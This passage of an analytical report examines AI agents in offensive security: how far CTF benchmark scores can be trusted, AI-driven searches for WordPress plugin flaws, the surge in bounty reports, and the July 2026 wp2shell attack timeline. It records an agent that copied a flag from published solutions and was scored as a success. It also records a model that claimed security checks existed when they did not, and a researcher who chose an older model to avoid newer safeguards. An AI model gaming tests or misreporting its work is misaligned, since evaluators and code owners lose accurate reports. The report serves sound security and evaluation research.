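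The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly warns that the simulated company networks in its tests lack some of the defences of real ones. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts. These scores predate Astra, so they should not be read as the current limit.

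A small site without a firewall or prompt updates is much closer to the undefended laboratory copy than to Irregular's hardened targets. An attacker who works at scale can still profit from the sites that lack a firewall. Laboratory success rates are too high for a well-protected site, but probably roughly accurate for a neglected one that still runs the flawed version.

### How agents obtain their answers

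A correct flag does not prove that the agent broke in. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges in web security and other fields, such as cryptography. The models recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of these, the record showed that the agent had carried out an attack. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the answer by reasoning. For the remaining 16.2%, the record supported neither explanation.

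Exposed flags were a more common reason than memorised answers. In 151 cases the agent could read the flag without an attack, and in 17 it had recalled the flag or looked it up. In one web challenge, a network fault prevented Claude Opus 4.8 from reaching the target, and it copied the flag from the organisers' published solution instead. The usual scoring method counted this as a success.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that models obtained by carrying out an attack, every model's score fell, by between 17.4% and 22.6%. Scores from challenges that rely on flags alone are therefore likely to be too high. The drop varied more between benchmarks than between models, so no single correction fits every benchmark. Two language models classified most of the solves as genuine or not, but security researchers who rechecked a sample without seeing the results agreed with 93.5% of the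 "genuine" labels.

A search for copied flags will also miss cases where a model remembers how someone else solved a challenge and repeats the attack step by step, because the record will look as if the model worked out the solution itself. In CTFusion, a test described by He and colleagues, the success rate fell by 29% after its makers removed the cases of memorisation they had detected. Milner and colleagues report that agents in the CTFusion study solved 14.4% of an older, widely reused set of challenges but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. Some of that difference may be because the live challenges were harder.

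If a model scores well because it has memorized published write-ups of the flaws being tested, the score is still a fair measure of the threat to a site with a two-year-old plugin flaw, since a real attacker can look up the same write-ups. It would overstate the threat from a flaw that has just been announced.

### Hints, limits and long tasks

Public descriptions of known flaws are legitimate help to give an agent in a test, because attackers have them too. Other kinds of help are artificial, and their effect can be large. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (August 2026), Shao, Fang and colleagues built a task in which an agent had to find a piece of information on a small network, carry out eight other actions and then use the information. In a first round of runs on this and two similar tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15. The model appeared not to retain the information it had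 found.

Nine of the ten failed runs never found the information. The researchers then ran a larger experiment on 92 versions of the task. Some runs received a short message explaining which services were websites and which were for remote logins, while others received an irrelevant message of the same length. The explanation raised the share of runs that found the information from 65.5% to 95.4%, and nearly all of those runs finished the task.

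An early mistake can therefore hide a skill the agent has and make its results too low. A single hint can prevent the mistake, but the results then overstate what attackers without the hint could do. No fixed correction works across models, because the same hint had the opposite effect on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Limits on time and money lower the agents' scores. Milner and colleagues capped spending on each attempt at $3 and Liu and colleagues at $5, while Bouchari and colleagues allowed 50 steps. These caps are reasonable for researchers who have to run hundreds of attempts, but an attacker who needs one working exploit for a plugin on 100,000 sites could reasonably spend hundreds of dollars on it.

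Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts and found that the causes changed with the length of the task. On XBOW, where an attack typically takes one to three steps, better tools resolved 68% of the failures. On a simulated company network, where agents had to link five to ten steps across several computers, 79% of the failures persisted whatever tools the agents had, because they lost track of what they had found or kept following a dead end. Breaking into a small site through a flawed plugin is usually a short attack, so agents' difficulty with long attacks gives the site little protection compared with a large company.

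## Searches for new flaws in real website software

In 2026 security companies, a journalist and the owner of a hosting company, among others, searched for new flaws in software that live sites were running. Unlike the programs in a benchmark, such software may have no serious flaw to find.

### Three hundred plugin flaws in three days

The largest set of flaws came in May 2026 from researchers at two security companies, TrendAI and CHT Security. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, they spent three days building a system that reads plugin code and tests each suspected flaw on a running copy of the plugin. In 72 hours of scanning, the system found more than 300 critical zero-days in WordPress plugins. The researchers checked each flaw by hand and reported it before publishing their results.

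The models used about 222 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Steven Yu of TrendAI converted this to an average of $20 per flaw. The token count covers the campaign, so the average presumably includes scans that found nothing, but not people's time. Checking each flaw took 30 to 60 minutes, or 150 to 300 hours for 300 flaws. At $50 an hour, the rate Fang and colleagues assumed for a human expert, that adds $25 to $50 per flaw, more than the models cost. These figures exclude the cost of building the system and contacting the plugin developers.

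A criminal could skip much of that work. He wouldn't need to contact authors or check all 300 findings, because one good flaw in a popular plugin would be enough. But he would have to pay for the whole search to get the few flaws worth using. If one finding in fifty suited mass exploitation (an invented ratio), each usable flaw would cost $1,000 to find.

Help Net Security doesn't report the number of plugins scanned or how many sites use them. It puts the total number of WordPress plugins at more than a million, compared with 70,000 in the public directory, so some of the 300 flaws may be in plugins that hardly anyone has installed. Yu cautioned that the cost of finding flaws depends on the quality of the code, which varies widely among WordPress plugins, and that flaws in other software might cost more to find.

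Some obstacles had little to do with the model's ability. Testing certain flaws requires a working payment account, a valid login or a code sent by text message. Sometimes a person has to decide whether a suspicious feature is a flaw.

### A reporter's first attempt

In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a flaw in the plugin WPIDE in six hours with two free AI models. Otto is a reporter at the news site CyberScoop and had no coding experience. WPIDE is used on more than 40,000 sites and lets administrators edit files and run code from their dashboard.

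Otto wanted software that people relied on but thousands of experts had not already examined. Google's Gemini suggested WordPress plugins, then plugins that handle files, and Otto chose WPIDE. He followed the model's instructions without understanding some of the terms. He reported a flaw in WPIDE to Patchstack, which rewards reports of WordPress flaws, and Patchstack confirmed it 24 hours later.

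Otto (2026), in *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4*, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, which ranks as high. CyberScoop calls it critical in its summary, but that rating starts at 9.0. The attacker needs no account but must trick a logged-in administrator. Doing this separately for each site would raise c, the cost per attempt in the break-even model, so the flaw is poorly suited to mass exploitation.

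The flaw was also left over from an older one, made public in July 2026, that the developer had only partly fixed. Checking whether a repair is complete is usually easier than searching for a flaw with no starting point. The developer released a full fix on 8 November, nine days after Otto's report.

The experiment is good evidence that a novice can find a real flaw with free tools, but it can't show how often novices succeed. The six-hour figure comes from one successful search, and a reporter who found nothing would have had a much weaker story to publish. The models were free, but Otto, Patchstack's reviewers and the plugin's developer all spent time on the flaw. Otto also covers security for a living, so he knew more about where to report a flaw than most beginners would.

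### Experts who chose their targets

Many hosting companies manage their servers with a control panel called cPanel. It is part of the hosting layer, where the bakery's owner can't install fixes. *New Age of Collisions* (2026), by the security company Searchlight Cyber, describes how its researchers drew on earlier work in choosing cPanel as a target. They had studied it before AI models were much help with such work, and returned to it in late March 2026. They used AI to make the program's code readable and to look for flaws. By 4 April they could get past the login without a password. The company behind cPanel lists every version after 11.40 as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 9.8.

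In late April the team learned that attackers had found the flaw first and were already exploiting it, with the earliest signs dating from February. Searchlight Cyber suspects that the attackers had the same idea of examining widely used software, but offers no evidence that they used AI. It also does not say when it told cPanel about the login flaw.

The team found a second, less serious flaw that let an outsider who knew or guessed a valid email address on the server read any file there. When they tried common addresses on 200 of their customers' servers, about 20 attempts succeeded. This is a rare measurement of p, the share of attempts that succeed against real systems. The same attack might work every time in a laboratory, where the researchers would create the email account themselves.

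Searchlight Cyber gives no cost for the cPanel work. It puts the computing cost of a later discovery in WordPress core at about $25, but its *wp2shell* (2026) stresses that the researcher still had to decide where to look, direct the model and check its output.

*The Illusion of a Lock*, an August 2026 guest post on the blog of the website security company Sucuri, describes a smaller search. The researcher reports reviewing dozens of lesser-known plugins with Claude Opus 4.8 and confirming 16 flaws, most of them previously unreported. The researcher chose the plugins and counted a flaw only after reproducing it on a freshly restored test site. The post does not give the cost or the hours spent.

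The model made some confident mistakes. It described a permission check that the code didn't contain. It also judged one database flaw very likely to be exploitable, but the attack failed on the test site because another programming mistake happened to block it. Human experts can overrate flaws too. A public advisory gave one plugin's flaw a score of 9.8, but the researcher could not reproduce the dangerous result on default settings.

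Newer Claude models were available, but the researcher kept to Opus 4.8 because their safeguards restricted security work.

### A thousand plugins a week

Austin Ginder runs a WordPress hosting company and isn't a security researcher. In anchor.host's *My AI Security Pipeline for WordPress Plugins*, he reports auditing 918 plugin and theme versions in a week on a $200-a-month subscription. A week's share of that price is about five cents per version, though paying by the token would probably cost much more for such heavy use.

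The five cents covers only a list of suspected flaws. Ginder tests each one on a fresh WordPress site, because the model is much better at spotting code that looks exploitable than at predicting whether an attack would get past WordPress's own defences. In May 2026, Patchstack accepted ten of his reports, marked seven as duplicates and rejected five. Two of the ten scored 9.8 or above. He earned about $550 that month.

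By the time he wrote, Ginder had audited all 71 plugins with at least 500,000 installations, but only 13% of those in his lowest group, which had between 1,000 and 10,000. By the break-even argument, cheaper exploits increase the risk most for rarely used plugins, which Ginder, a well-meaning searcher, left until last.

### The surge in reports

Many people now do what Ginder does, and the teams that receive their reports have struggled to keep up. Wordfence's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws, received 325 reports in July 2025 (Wordfence, 2025) and 486 in October. By March 2026 the monthly total had reached 1,718.

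Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) puts the growth since October at 453%, but these figures show a rise of about 250% from October to March. The 453% would roughly fit a comparison with July. The article also reports that the share of submissions in which researchers said they had used "some form of AI" rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by spring. These shares are self-reported, and the phrase could mean anything from an autonomous search to help with the wording.

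The March figures below come from Wordfence (2026) and the April figures from Wordfence's next monthly report.

| What happened to the reports | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as in scope | 318 (19%) | 180 (14%) |
| Out of scope | 306 (18%) | 165 (13%) |
| Rejected | 748 (44%) | 572 (44%) |
| Duplicate | 346 (20%) | 371 (29%) |
| Total | 1,718 | 1,288 |

The share of reports accepted doesn't show how many described real flaws, because a report can be out of scope if the plugin has too few users or only a trusted user could exploit the flaw. Wordfence rejected one of Ginder's proven flaws on such grounds. Even so, few reports concerned the most dangerous flaws. Wordfence counted 56 "high threat" flaws, which could let an attacker take over the whole site with no account or only a basic one, in March and 52 in April.

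The rewards may help explain the poor quality of the reports. Wordfence paid $37,054 for April, an average of $29 per report received. If checking a finding takes 30 minutes to an hour, as it did for Yu's team, and an hour is worth $50, the check costs $25 to $50. Someone who submits the model's suggestions unchecked saves most of that expense and leaves the checking to Wordfence's staff.

Patchstack had the same problem. *The Future of The Patchstack Bug Bounty Program* (Jong, 2026) mentions more than 20 reports of the same flaw from different researchers. It also mentions untested claims, such as a report that visitors could upload any file to a plugin that accepted only images.

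The team responsible for WordPress itself had the sharpest rise in reports. For about a decade it received 20 to 30 a month, according to WordPress' *The Core Security Initiative*. It received 450 in July 2026 and 773 in August, and the year's total of more than 3,000 exceeds that of the previous twelve years combined. Many of the reports must have been valid, because the team has closed more than 50 critical or high-severity flaws since mid-July. Patchstack counted six low-priority core flaws for all of 2025. The two organisations may grade severity differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

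People can also find large numbers of flaws without AI when they have a reason to look. In October 2024, well before most of the models described here, Patchstack ran an event that opened its programme to plugins with very few users. It received 1,571 valid reports in a month and paid a little over $17,000 in rewards, or about $11 per flaw. That figure is a poor comparison with TrendAI's $20 because it leaves out the researchers' unpaid hours. But given how many flaws the event turned up, AI adds less to the search for plugin flaws than the headline figures imply.

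### How the programmes are coping

Most programmes have responded by accepting fewer reports. On 1 June 2026, Patchstack stopped accepting most reports of flaws that can be exploited only with a contributor's account, which an administrator has to grant. It also began banning people for a week if they submitted untested claims. WordPress (2026) made a similar change in September for its plugins and websites, but not for WordPress core. Google went further and stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

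Jong defends the narrower rules by saying that nearly all the serious WordPress flaws Patchstack has seen attackers exploit required either no account or only the kind any subscriber or customer has. If so, the programme is mostly turning away flaws that attackers ignore, though it may still lose some useful reports. Ginder calculated that work that earned him $550 in May would have earned nothing in June. He sends unrewarded findings directly to the plugin's author, but others may not bother.

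The WordPress team also brought in more volunteers and used AI to sort its reports, with people making the final decision. It cut its queue of unexamined reports from 359 to fewer than 100. In *Rudy Faile on How WordPress Is Fighting Exploding AI-Driven Vulnerabilities* (Wrigley, 2026), the head of security operations at Automattic, a company closely involved in WordPress, also expects human review to remain important.

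Plugin repairs are harder to coordinate because each author has to fix their own code. WordPress's *Protect The Shire* (2026) announced an effort in June to secure all the code in the project's directories and to make more room for reviewing it. But a central team can't make authors reply. After the 2024 event, Patchstack reported that many authors could not be reached and that WordPress had temporarily closed more than 1,000 plugins and themes.

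### Plugins written by AI

People also use AI to write plugins, so it may be adding flaws while others use it to remove them. The evidence for this is indirect. Wordfence asks researchers whether they used AI to find a flaw, and its monthly reports sort flaws by type, number of installations and the access an attacker needs, but none of this shows whether AI wrote the faulty code. A rise in flaws per plugin wouldn't show that AI was adding them either, because many more people are now looking for flaws.

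Sucuri's guest author reports that many of the flaws in that review sat behind what looked like a security check but didn't work, and that Claude sometimes reported protection that wasn't there. This is a concern because a model that overlooks a missing check when it reviews code might also leave one out when it writes code. A site owner who asked for a booking form and can't read PHP would have no way of noticing.

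Wordfence's founder, Mark Maunder, considers it risky to replace WordPress by having agents write a new publishing system for each customer. He argues that each system would need its own logins and permissions, which WordPress's developers have spent years getting right.

Such flaws may not attract attackers. A plugin that a model wrote for one bakery has only one user, far fewer than an attacker would plausibly need to break even. The risk would be greater if the model made the same mistake for thousands of customers, because one exploit might then work on many of their sites with small changes. Researchers could investigate this by running the same search on AI-written and human-written plugins of similar size and purpose.

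### From flaws found to sites at risk

Reports have increased much faster than published flaws. In one week of October 2025, Wordfence added 189 flaws from 55 researchers to its public database. In the last full week of June 2026, it added 201 flaws from 112 researchers (Wordfence, 2026), or 6% more flaws from about twice as many people. Two weeks are a small sample, and backlogs or narrower rules could have lowered the second count. But Wordfence's pace for early 2026 was also close to Patchstack's total for 2025, so much of the extra effort has probably gone into duplicates and mistakes.

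Published flaws may also affect few sites. In April 2025, Wordfence calculated in *The World’s Leading Quality WordPress Vulnerability Intelligence Provider* (2025) that 73.8% of the flaws Patchstack had published that year were in software with fewer than 1,000 installations. Wordfence was arguing that Patchstack, its competitor, prioritized the number of flaws it published, so it had a strong incentive to choose an unflattering statistic. The figure is still consistent with the fact that most products in the field have few users.

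Attackers also leave many published flaws alone. More than four months after the earlier WPIDE flaw became public, OffSeq, a threat-tracking service, had found no reports of anyone exploiting it and had seen no attacks on its own sensors. Someone may still have used it, but a mass campaign would have been hard to miss.

Finding a flaw can make sites safer if the finder reports it and the developer fixes it before attackers discover it. The benefit depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaw, and the overlap between independent searches gives some idea of that. Suppose two teams search the same plugins independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, each team has found half of what the other found, which suggests that their tools could find about 200 flaws in total. Fixing the 150 they found between them would remove three-quarters of those. If only five were the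 same, the estimated total would be 2,000, and fixing all 195 they found would remove about a tenth.

By that reasoning, the many duplicates at Wordfence and Patchstack suggest that defenders are finding a good part of what an attacker with similar tools would find. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because bounty hunters all look for the flaws that pay, often in the same plugins, and so overlap more than independent searchers would. Ginder also found that a third of the 5,000 most-installed plugins released an update within 30 days, and any update can introduce new flaws. Better models will also find flaws that today's models miss.

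Defenders are also searching for flaws themselves. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) describes PRISM, an AI system the company launched about three months before the article appeared in July. By then, PRISM had found 202 flaws. It accounted for 88 published flaws in the latest 30 days, more than any human researcher in the programme.

A fix protects only the sites that install it, and publishing one shows attackers where to look. *Critical WordPress WP Rocket Vulnerability Exploited Days After Patching* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in WP Rocket, a plugin that speeds up sites, within days of its repair. Attackers also targeted two of the flaws that Wordfence highlighted from its April reports, in the form plugins Kali Forms and Ninja Forms. These discoveries probably helped owners who update promptly, but they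 may have exposed other owners to attacks that would otherwise have come later or never.

Site owners can't get fixes for new flaws in abandoned plugins. When WordPress closes a plugin, it stops new downloads, but the copies already installed keep running. By Wordfence's count in April 2025, 69.6% of all the flaws Patchstack had ever published still had no fix.

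## The WordPress flaw of July 2026, from discovery to mass attack

The flaw found in July 2026 was in WordPress core, which has its own security team, unlike an abandoned plugin, so this was close to the best case for site owners. The researcher who found the flaw reported it privately, and WordPress published a fix, apparently before any attacker had used it. But attackers were trying the flaw on live sites within hours.

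Searchlight Cyber, the researcher's employer, named the vulnerability wp2shell. It combines two flaws, one of them an SQL injection, to let a stranger with no account run code on the server of a standard WordPress site. WordPress core had not had a critical flaw of this kind for nearly a decade, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

### Ten hours and $25 of computing

The researcher, Adam Kues, describes the discovery in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) ("RCE", or remote code execution, means running code on someone else's machine). He had read that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved a well-known mathematics problem, and that OpenAI had published the instructions it gave the model. He adapted those instructions, gave the Sol Ultra version WordPress's source code, and told it to search for at least six hours.

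When Kues came back, the model's output described a way to read a site's database without logging in. He didn't quite believe it, because so many people had already examined WordPress. He set up a fresh site on a remote server and asked the model for the administrator's email address, which it produced within a couple of minutes. WordPress doesn't store passwords in readable form, so reading the database doesn't normally give an attacker control of the site. Kues asked the model whether it could go further, and about four hours later it had a way to take over the site.

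Kues spent less time on the search than the model did, but his part mattered. He picked the target and wrote instructions that guarded against habits he had seen in other models, such as looking up hints or assuming conditions that no real attacker could count on. He checked the first result on a realistic site and decided to pursue it. Afterwards he spent a day working out what the model had done and writing a report for WordPress. The model wrote the last part of the exploit in four hours, but Kues took "much, much longer to understand" it.

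A criminal could have skipped most of that last day, because an exploit works whether or not its user understands it. They would still have had to choose a target and run the check on a test site. Kues thinks that models handle such decisions poorly, and that researchers will spend more of their time making them as models take over the technical work.

The $25 is half a week's share of a $200 monthly subscription. As with Ginder's five cents per plugin, paying by the token might have cost much more. The figure also covers only the search that succeeded. If nine similar searches of other well-guarded programs had found nothing (nine is an invented number), the computing cost of finding the flaw would be $250. At $50 an hour, the rate used earlier for a human expert, Kues's day of follow-up work comes to about $400, or 16 times the $25 computing cost.

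Kues notes that brokers, who buy exploits and resell them, pay up to $500,000 for a flaw like this one. That is 20,000 times what the computing cost, but brokers are paying for a secret that nobody else has, and the price should fall if many people can find such secrets for $25. An attacker who went after small sites directly would need to earn far less than $500,000 to make a profit. If each site he tried earned him a hundredth of a cent more than it cost, he would recover a fixed cost of $425, for the computing and a day's work, after about 4 million sites.

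Kues makes no general claims about AI, but he is completely confident that no researcher could have found and finished the exploit in ten hours without AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* estimates that people would have needed weeks or months without AI, a figure that does not come from Kues's account. Both claims are judgements, since nobody gave the same task to a team without AI.

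Some evidence suggests that other people were close to making the same discovery. WordPress (2026) credits a separate team of three with reporting one of the two flaws in time for the same update, but its release notes don't say how the team found it. The decade without a comparable flaw is also weak evidence that this one was hard to find, because most of it was new. The full attack works only on versions released since December 2025, so human researchers had about seven months to notice it.

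### When the attacks began

Searchlight Cyber warned its customers about the flaw more than two days before the fix came out. Everyone else learned of it on Friday, 17 July, when WordPress released the repaired versions and began forcing automatic updates.

*Ninety minutes* (Jong, 2026) reports the best-known figure, that Patchstack saw the first real attempts to exploit the flaw about 90 minutes after the release. By then the fix had been visible in WordPress's public code for three hours, so anyone following the project could have compared the old code with the new.

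Jong doesn't say what time of day the first attempts arrived, and the time of the release is uncertain. Patrowl's *WordPress wp2shell Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the release at 16:00 UTC but also describes it as happening on a Friday afternoon in the United States, although 16:00 UTC was noon in New York. WordPress announced the fix on its public channels at 18:53 UTC. Depending on which time is closer to the actual release, the first attempts Patchstack recorded arrived between about 17:30 and 20:30 UTC. If the earlier end of that range is right, attackers started before WordPress announced the fix.

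Other companies noticed the attacks later. Wordfence saw its first probe at 23:29 UTC and its first clear attempt to use the SQL injection 13 minutes after that. The security company ELLIO runs a network of honeypots, and its *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026) dates the first probe to 08:12 the next morning.

| Company | First attempt seen (UTC) | Time after release | Where it was looking |
|---|---|---|---|
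| Patchstack | 17 July, about 17:30 to 20:30 | 1.5 hours | Customers' live sites that still ran a vulnerable version |
| Wordfence | 17 July, 23:29 | 4.5 to 7.5 hours | Live sites of paying customers |
| ELLIO | 18 July, 08:12 | 13 to 16 hours | 700 decoys |

All three can be right. Each company sees only the requests that reach its own customers or decoys, and the first attackers tried only some sites. An attacker who already had a list of WordPress sites would probably have started with those, and a decoy is less likely to be on such a list than a real business. The companies may also define an attack differently. Wordfence says its early traffic could have come from researchers or attackers, and Jong doesn't explain how Patchstack distinguished a "real" attempt from a test.

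The start of the mass attack is just as hard to date. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) puts it on 18 July but gives no threshold for what counts as a mass attack. ELLIO puts it at midnight UTC at the start of 19 July, when it recorded 2,055 sessions in three hours. That was 29 to 32 hours after the release. In the ten days before 18 July, ELLIO's decoys received no requests to the part of WordPress that the attack used, so it is unlikely that anyone was exploiting the flaw widely before the fix. The decoys would not have detected a careful attack on a few chosen sites, however.

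Public exploit code appeared during the first night, at around 23:00 UTC according to Patrowl's timeline. The University of Toronto's *CanSSOC advisory* (2026) notes that most of the early attempts got only as far as the SQL injection, and that code for the full takeover came later. By Sunday, 19 July, the security company VulnCheck had verified more than two dozen different exploits, according to CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week*.

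Searchlight Cyber held back its technical details over the weekend and published them on Monday, 20 July. By then, two other teams had independently rebuilt the whole attack. ELLIO recorded its highest daily count, 7,214 sessions, on the day before publication, so attackers evidently did not need those details to get started.

On 21 July, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added both flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to be using. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), from UT Austin RSOC, a security centre that serves Texas universities and public bodies, reports that CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the more serious one. Anyone who waited for the listing before acting would have started four days after the release, more than two days into the mass attack.

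### Millions of attempts, far fewer takeovers

Less than a month after the fix, Wordfence had blocked more than 11 million attempts to use the flaw. That total covers only customers who pay for its firewall, a small share of its users, so the number of attempts across the web must have been far higher.

The total number of requests is a poor measure of how many people were attacking, because a single machine can send hundreds of thousands. The ten busiest internet addresses, which Wordfence lists, together sent at least 4 million requests, more than a third of the total. The total is also small compared with the firewall's usual load, which in early 2026 was about 100 million hostile or probing requests a day across all its users.

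Patchstack's count is much smaller, at more than 65,000 blocked attempts from over 1,500 addresses in the first few days. It covers a shorter period, and Patchstack switches on its rule for a flaw only on sites that have the flaw. Its count therefore leaves out the many requests that would have failed anyway because the site's owner had already updated. That makes it a better measure of the danger than Wordfence's count, which got more attention.

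ELLIO sorted its sessions by how far each one tried to go.

| Furthest step attempted | Sessions, 18–21 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for possible targets | about 5,000 | 44% |
| Checking whether the flaw was present | about 3,900 | 34% |
| Reading the database | about 2,500 | 22% |
| Reading login details or users' roles | 54 | 0.5% |
| Creating an administrator | 20 | 0.2% |
| Writing a webshell | 2 | 0.02% |

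Only 22 of about 11,500 sessions, or one in 500, tried to take over the site or leave something behind. The 20 attempts to create an administrator came from two addresses, and both attempts to write a webshell came from a third. In Patchstack's data, requests for the full takeover also came from three addresses.

These small shares probably understate the attackers' ambitions. Jong explains that attackers use the first probes to confirm that a site is vulnerable before putting more effort into it. If a decoy doesn't respond as a vulnerable site would, the attacker's software moves on, and the decoy never records the takeover attempt that would have followed. Decoys that imitated a vulnerable site more fully might have attracted more serious attacks.

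That may be why the security company watchTowr saw more takeovers. Its honeypots recorded tens of thousands of attempts, and different groups of attackers created more than 100 administrator accounts on them, according to The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in*. Even there, fewer than 1% of attempts seem to have produced a new account. But one success is enough to compromise a site, so a low success rate per attempt can still mean many compromised sites.

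Some of the traffic was probably harmless. Several tools in ELLIO's records identified themselves as scanners or checkers, and Jong says researchers testing the public exploit were probably one source. Owners, hosting companies and security firms also had good reason to check which sites were still vulnerable that weekend.

### The victims

Attackers broke into real sites. The incident-response company Hexastrike had already helped respond to several attacks by Sunday, 19 July, according to SecurityWeek. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that attackers were installing webshells on vulnerable servers, including one that was disguised as a plugin and had its own file manager. The Texas centre knew of no named university victim a week after the fix.

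None of these companies says how many sites were hacked in total. The closest evidence comes from Wordfence, which cleans up hacked sites and did not see the rise in compromised sites and requests for help that it usually sees after a serious, widespread flaw. Wordfence attributes this to the early discovery of the flaw and WordPress's response, which included the forced updates.

Jake Knott of watchTowr was much more pessimistic, saying that any site whose owner waited until Monday to install the fix was probably already compromised. For that to be true, attackers would have had to complete the takeover of most vulnerable sites in three days. The records from Patchstack and ELLIO show takeover attempts from only a handful of addresses, mostly against a few targets each, and a campaign on the scale Knott described should have brought Wordfence many customers.

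Wordfence's finding is not conclusive either. Its staff only see sites whose owners notice a problem and ask for help, and the most common malware on hacked WordPress sites hides from owners. An intruder might also have created an administrator account in July and left it unused for months. Owners who updated late would have been sensible to check for accounts they didn't recognise, since updating WordPress doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Still, thousands of sites may have been compromised, but probably not millions. If there had been hundreds of thousands of new victims, at least one cleaning service would probably have noticed.

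### Where the figure of 90 million came from

The Next Web reported that more than 400 million sites ran the affected versions, though many had since updated. Consultant Daniel Card sampled about 3,500 sites and estimated that less than 15% were vulnerable, which The Next Web said "still works out near 90 million".

Fifteen per cent of 400 million is 60 million, not 90 million, and since Card's figure was an upper limit, the answer should be "fewer than 60 million". Getting 90 million from 15% would require 600 million sites. Searchlight Cyber's first announcement cited an estimate of more than 500 million WordPress sites, which would give 75 million.

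The starting figure of 400 million sites running two recent WordPress versions is a bigger problem than the multiplication. It cannot be correct if Censys's June count of about 59 million WordPress entities is even roughly right.

| Vulnerable share | Number of WordPress sites assumed | Vulnerable sites |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, Card's upper limit | 400 million, from The Next Web | 60 million |
| 15% | 500 million, from Searchlight Cyber | 75 million |
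| 15% | 59 million, from Censys | 8.9 million |
| 5%, from one hosting company | 59 million | 3 million |

Only the Censys figure comes from a described scan, so the last two rows are more believable. For a random sample of 3,500 sites, the margin of error in Card's percentage would be only about one point either way. How he chose the sites matters more, and so does the day he checked them, because the forced updates were lowering the share hour by hour.

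The 5% comes from Canadian Web Hosting (2026), which searched its shared servers for vulnerable copies of WordPress and repaired them. By its final check on 7 August, it had found that about 5% of several thousand installations needed the fix. Many of these were old backups, abandoned test versions or copies in rubbish folders, some of which nobody could reach over the web. The share of live sites at risk at this company was therefore presumably below 5%. Other hosting companies may not have looked, and their share could be higher.

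Those forgotten copies were the biggest surprise of the search. A bakery that redesigned its site three years ago may still have the old version in a folder on the same server. If visitors can reach that folder and the copy runs an affected version, an attacker can use it the same way as the main site, and the owner has less reason to look at it.

When the flaw became public, 60% of the WordPress-using organisations that Wiz monitors had at least one vulnerable copy, and a quarter had one facing the internet. These figures count organisations rather than sites, so a company with 50 copies of WordPress counts as exposed if one of them is vulnerable. They also describe the position before most updates had arrived.

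The 7.4% of WordPress sites still on version 5 or older were safe from this attack, because versions before 6.8 contain neither flaw. Sites whose owners had promptly moved to version 7.0 were vulnerable until the next update. This is another case, like Vasek's web servers, in which using unpopular software protected people. But Canadian Web Hosting warns its customers against taking comfort from this. Sites on such old versions no longer get routine support and have many older flaws that attackers know well.

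### A comparison with 2014

Like wp2shell, the Drupal flaw of October 2014 involved an SQL injection and needed no login. Automated attacks began within hours of its announcement on 15 October, even though the attackers had no language model that could write an exploit. The security team's warning about the first seven hours came two weeks later.

The speed of the first attacks on WordPress was therefore not new. Ninety minutes is probably faster than the 2014 attacks, but the records from then are too imprecise to show by how much. In both cases, attackers compared the new code with the old, wrote a working exploit and ran it against every site they could find.

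The full wp2shell takeover was harder to carry out than the Drupal attack. The Drupal fix changed a single line, and a skilled person could see from it what had been wrong. Kues needed far longer than four hours to understand the wp2shell takeover, even with the finished exploit in front of him. Two teams still reproduced it over one weekend with only the fix to guide them, and at least some of the people doing such work used AI. Knott said that reproducing the flaws with the best models was "only a matter of time and tokens", and that watchTowr had recreated the critical one within minutes. His company's founder, Benjamin Harris, said that exploits that once took a day now appear in hours.

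If they are right, AI has removed a delay that used to protect owners when a flaw was complicated. The timeline only partly fits that. Most of the attackers that weekend used only the simpler first half of the method, much as attackers had in 2014. Tenable (2026) quotes a researcher who saw the first signs of the full takeover in real attacks on 20 July, three days after the fix. The earliest attempt to write a webshell that ELLIO recorded came on the evening of 18 July, but it used a different, simpler method and failed. The difficult part of wp2shell apparently still gave many owners another day or two.

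### The contribution of AI at each stage

AI contributed most to the discovery. A model did nearly all the technical work in ten hours, in software that experts had studied for years, and the person directing it needed a day or more to catch up. Nobody knows how much earlier the discovery came because of AI. It might have been years or only weeks, since another team had found one of the two flaws.

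Defenders benefited first in this case. Searchlight Cyber points out that criminals could use the same method, and attackers found the cPanel login flaw before its researchers did. An attacker who found wp2shell first could have used it for weeks against sites that had no fix to install. The researchers' discovery in July led to a dangerous weekend but probably prevented something worse.

AI probably saved attackers hours or days in turning the fix into an exploit, but the only direct evidence is statements from watchTowr, which was defending its clients. Nobody has shown how the criminals wrote their exploits. Many may have downloaded one of the two dozen that researchers had published, in which case AI helped them only through the researchers' work.

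There is no sign that AI helped attackers find the sites or send the requests. ELLIO recorded many ordinary scripts running on rented servers, and Jong describes criminals adding the new exploit to tools they already had. ELLIO concluded that one attacker was an automated tool because it sent dozens of requests within the same second. It had first looked human because it worked on a single decoy for a whole day, with a seven-hour gap, and seemed to come back to finish the job. The tool already included an exploit for the new flaw a day after the fix, but server records can't show whether a language model or a person wrote it.

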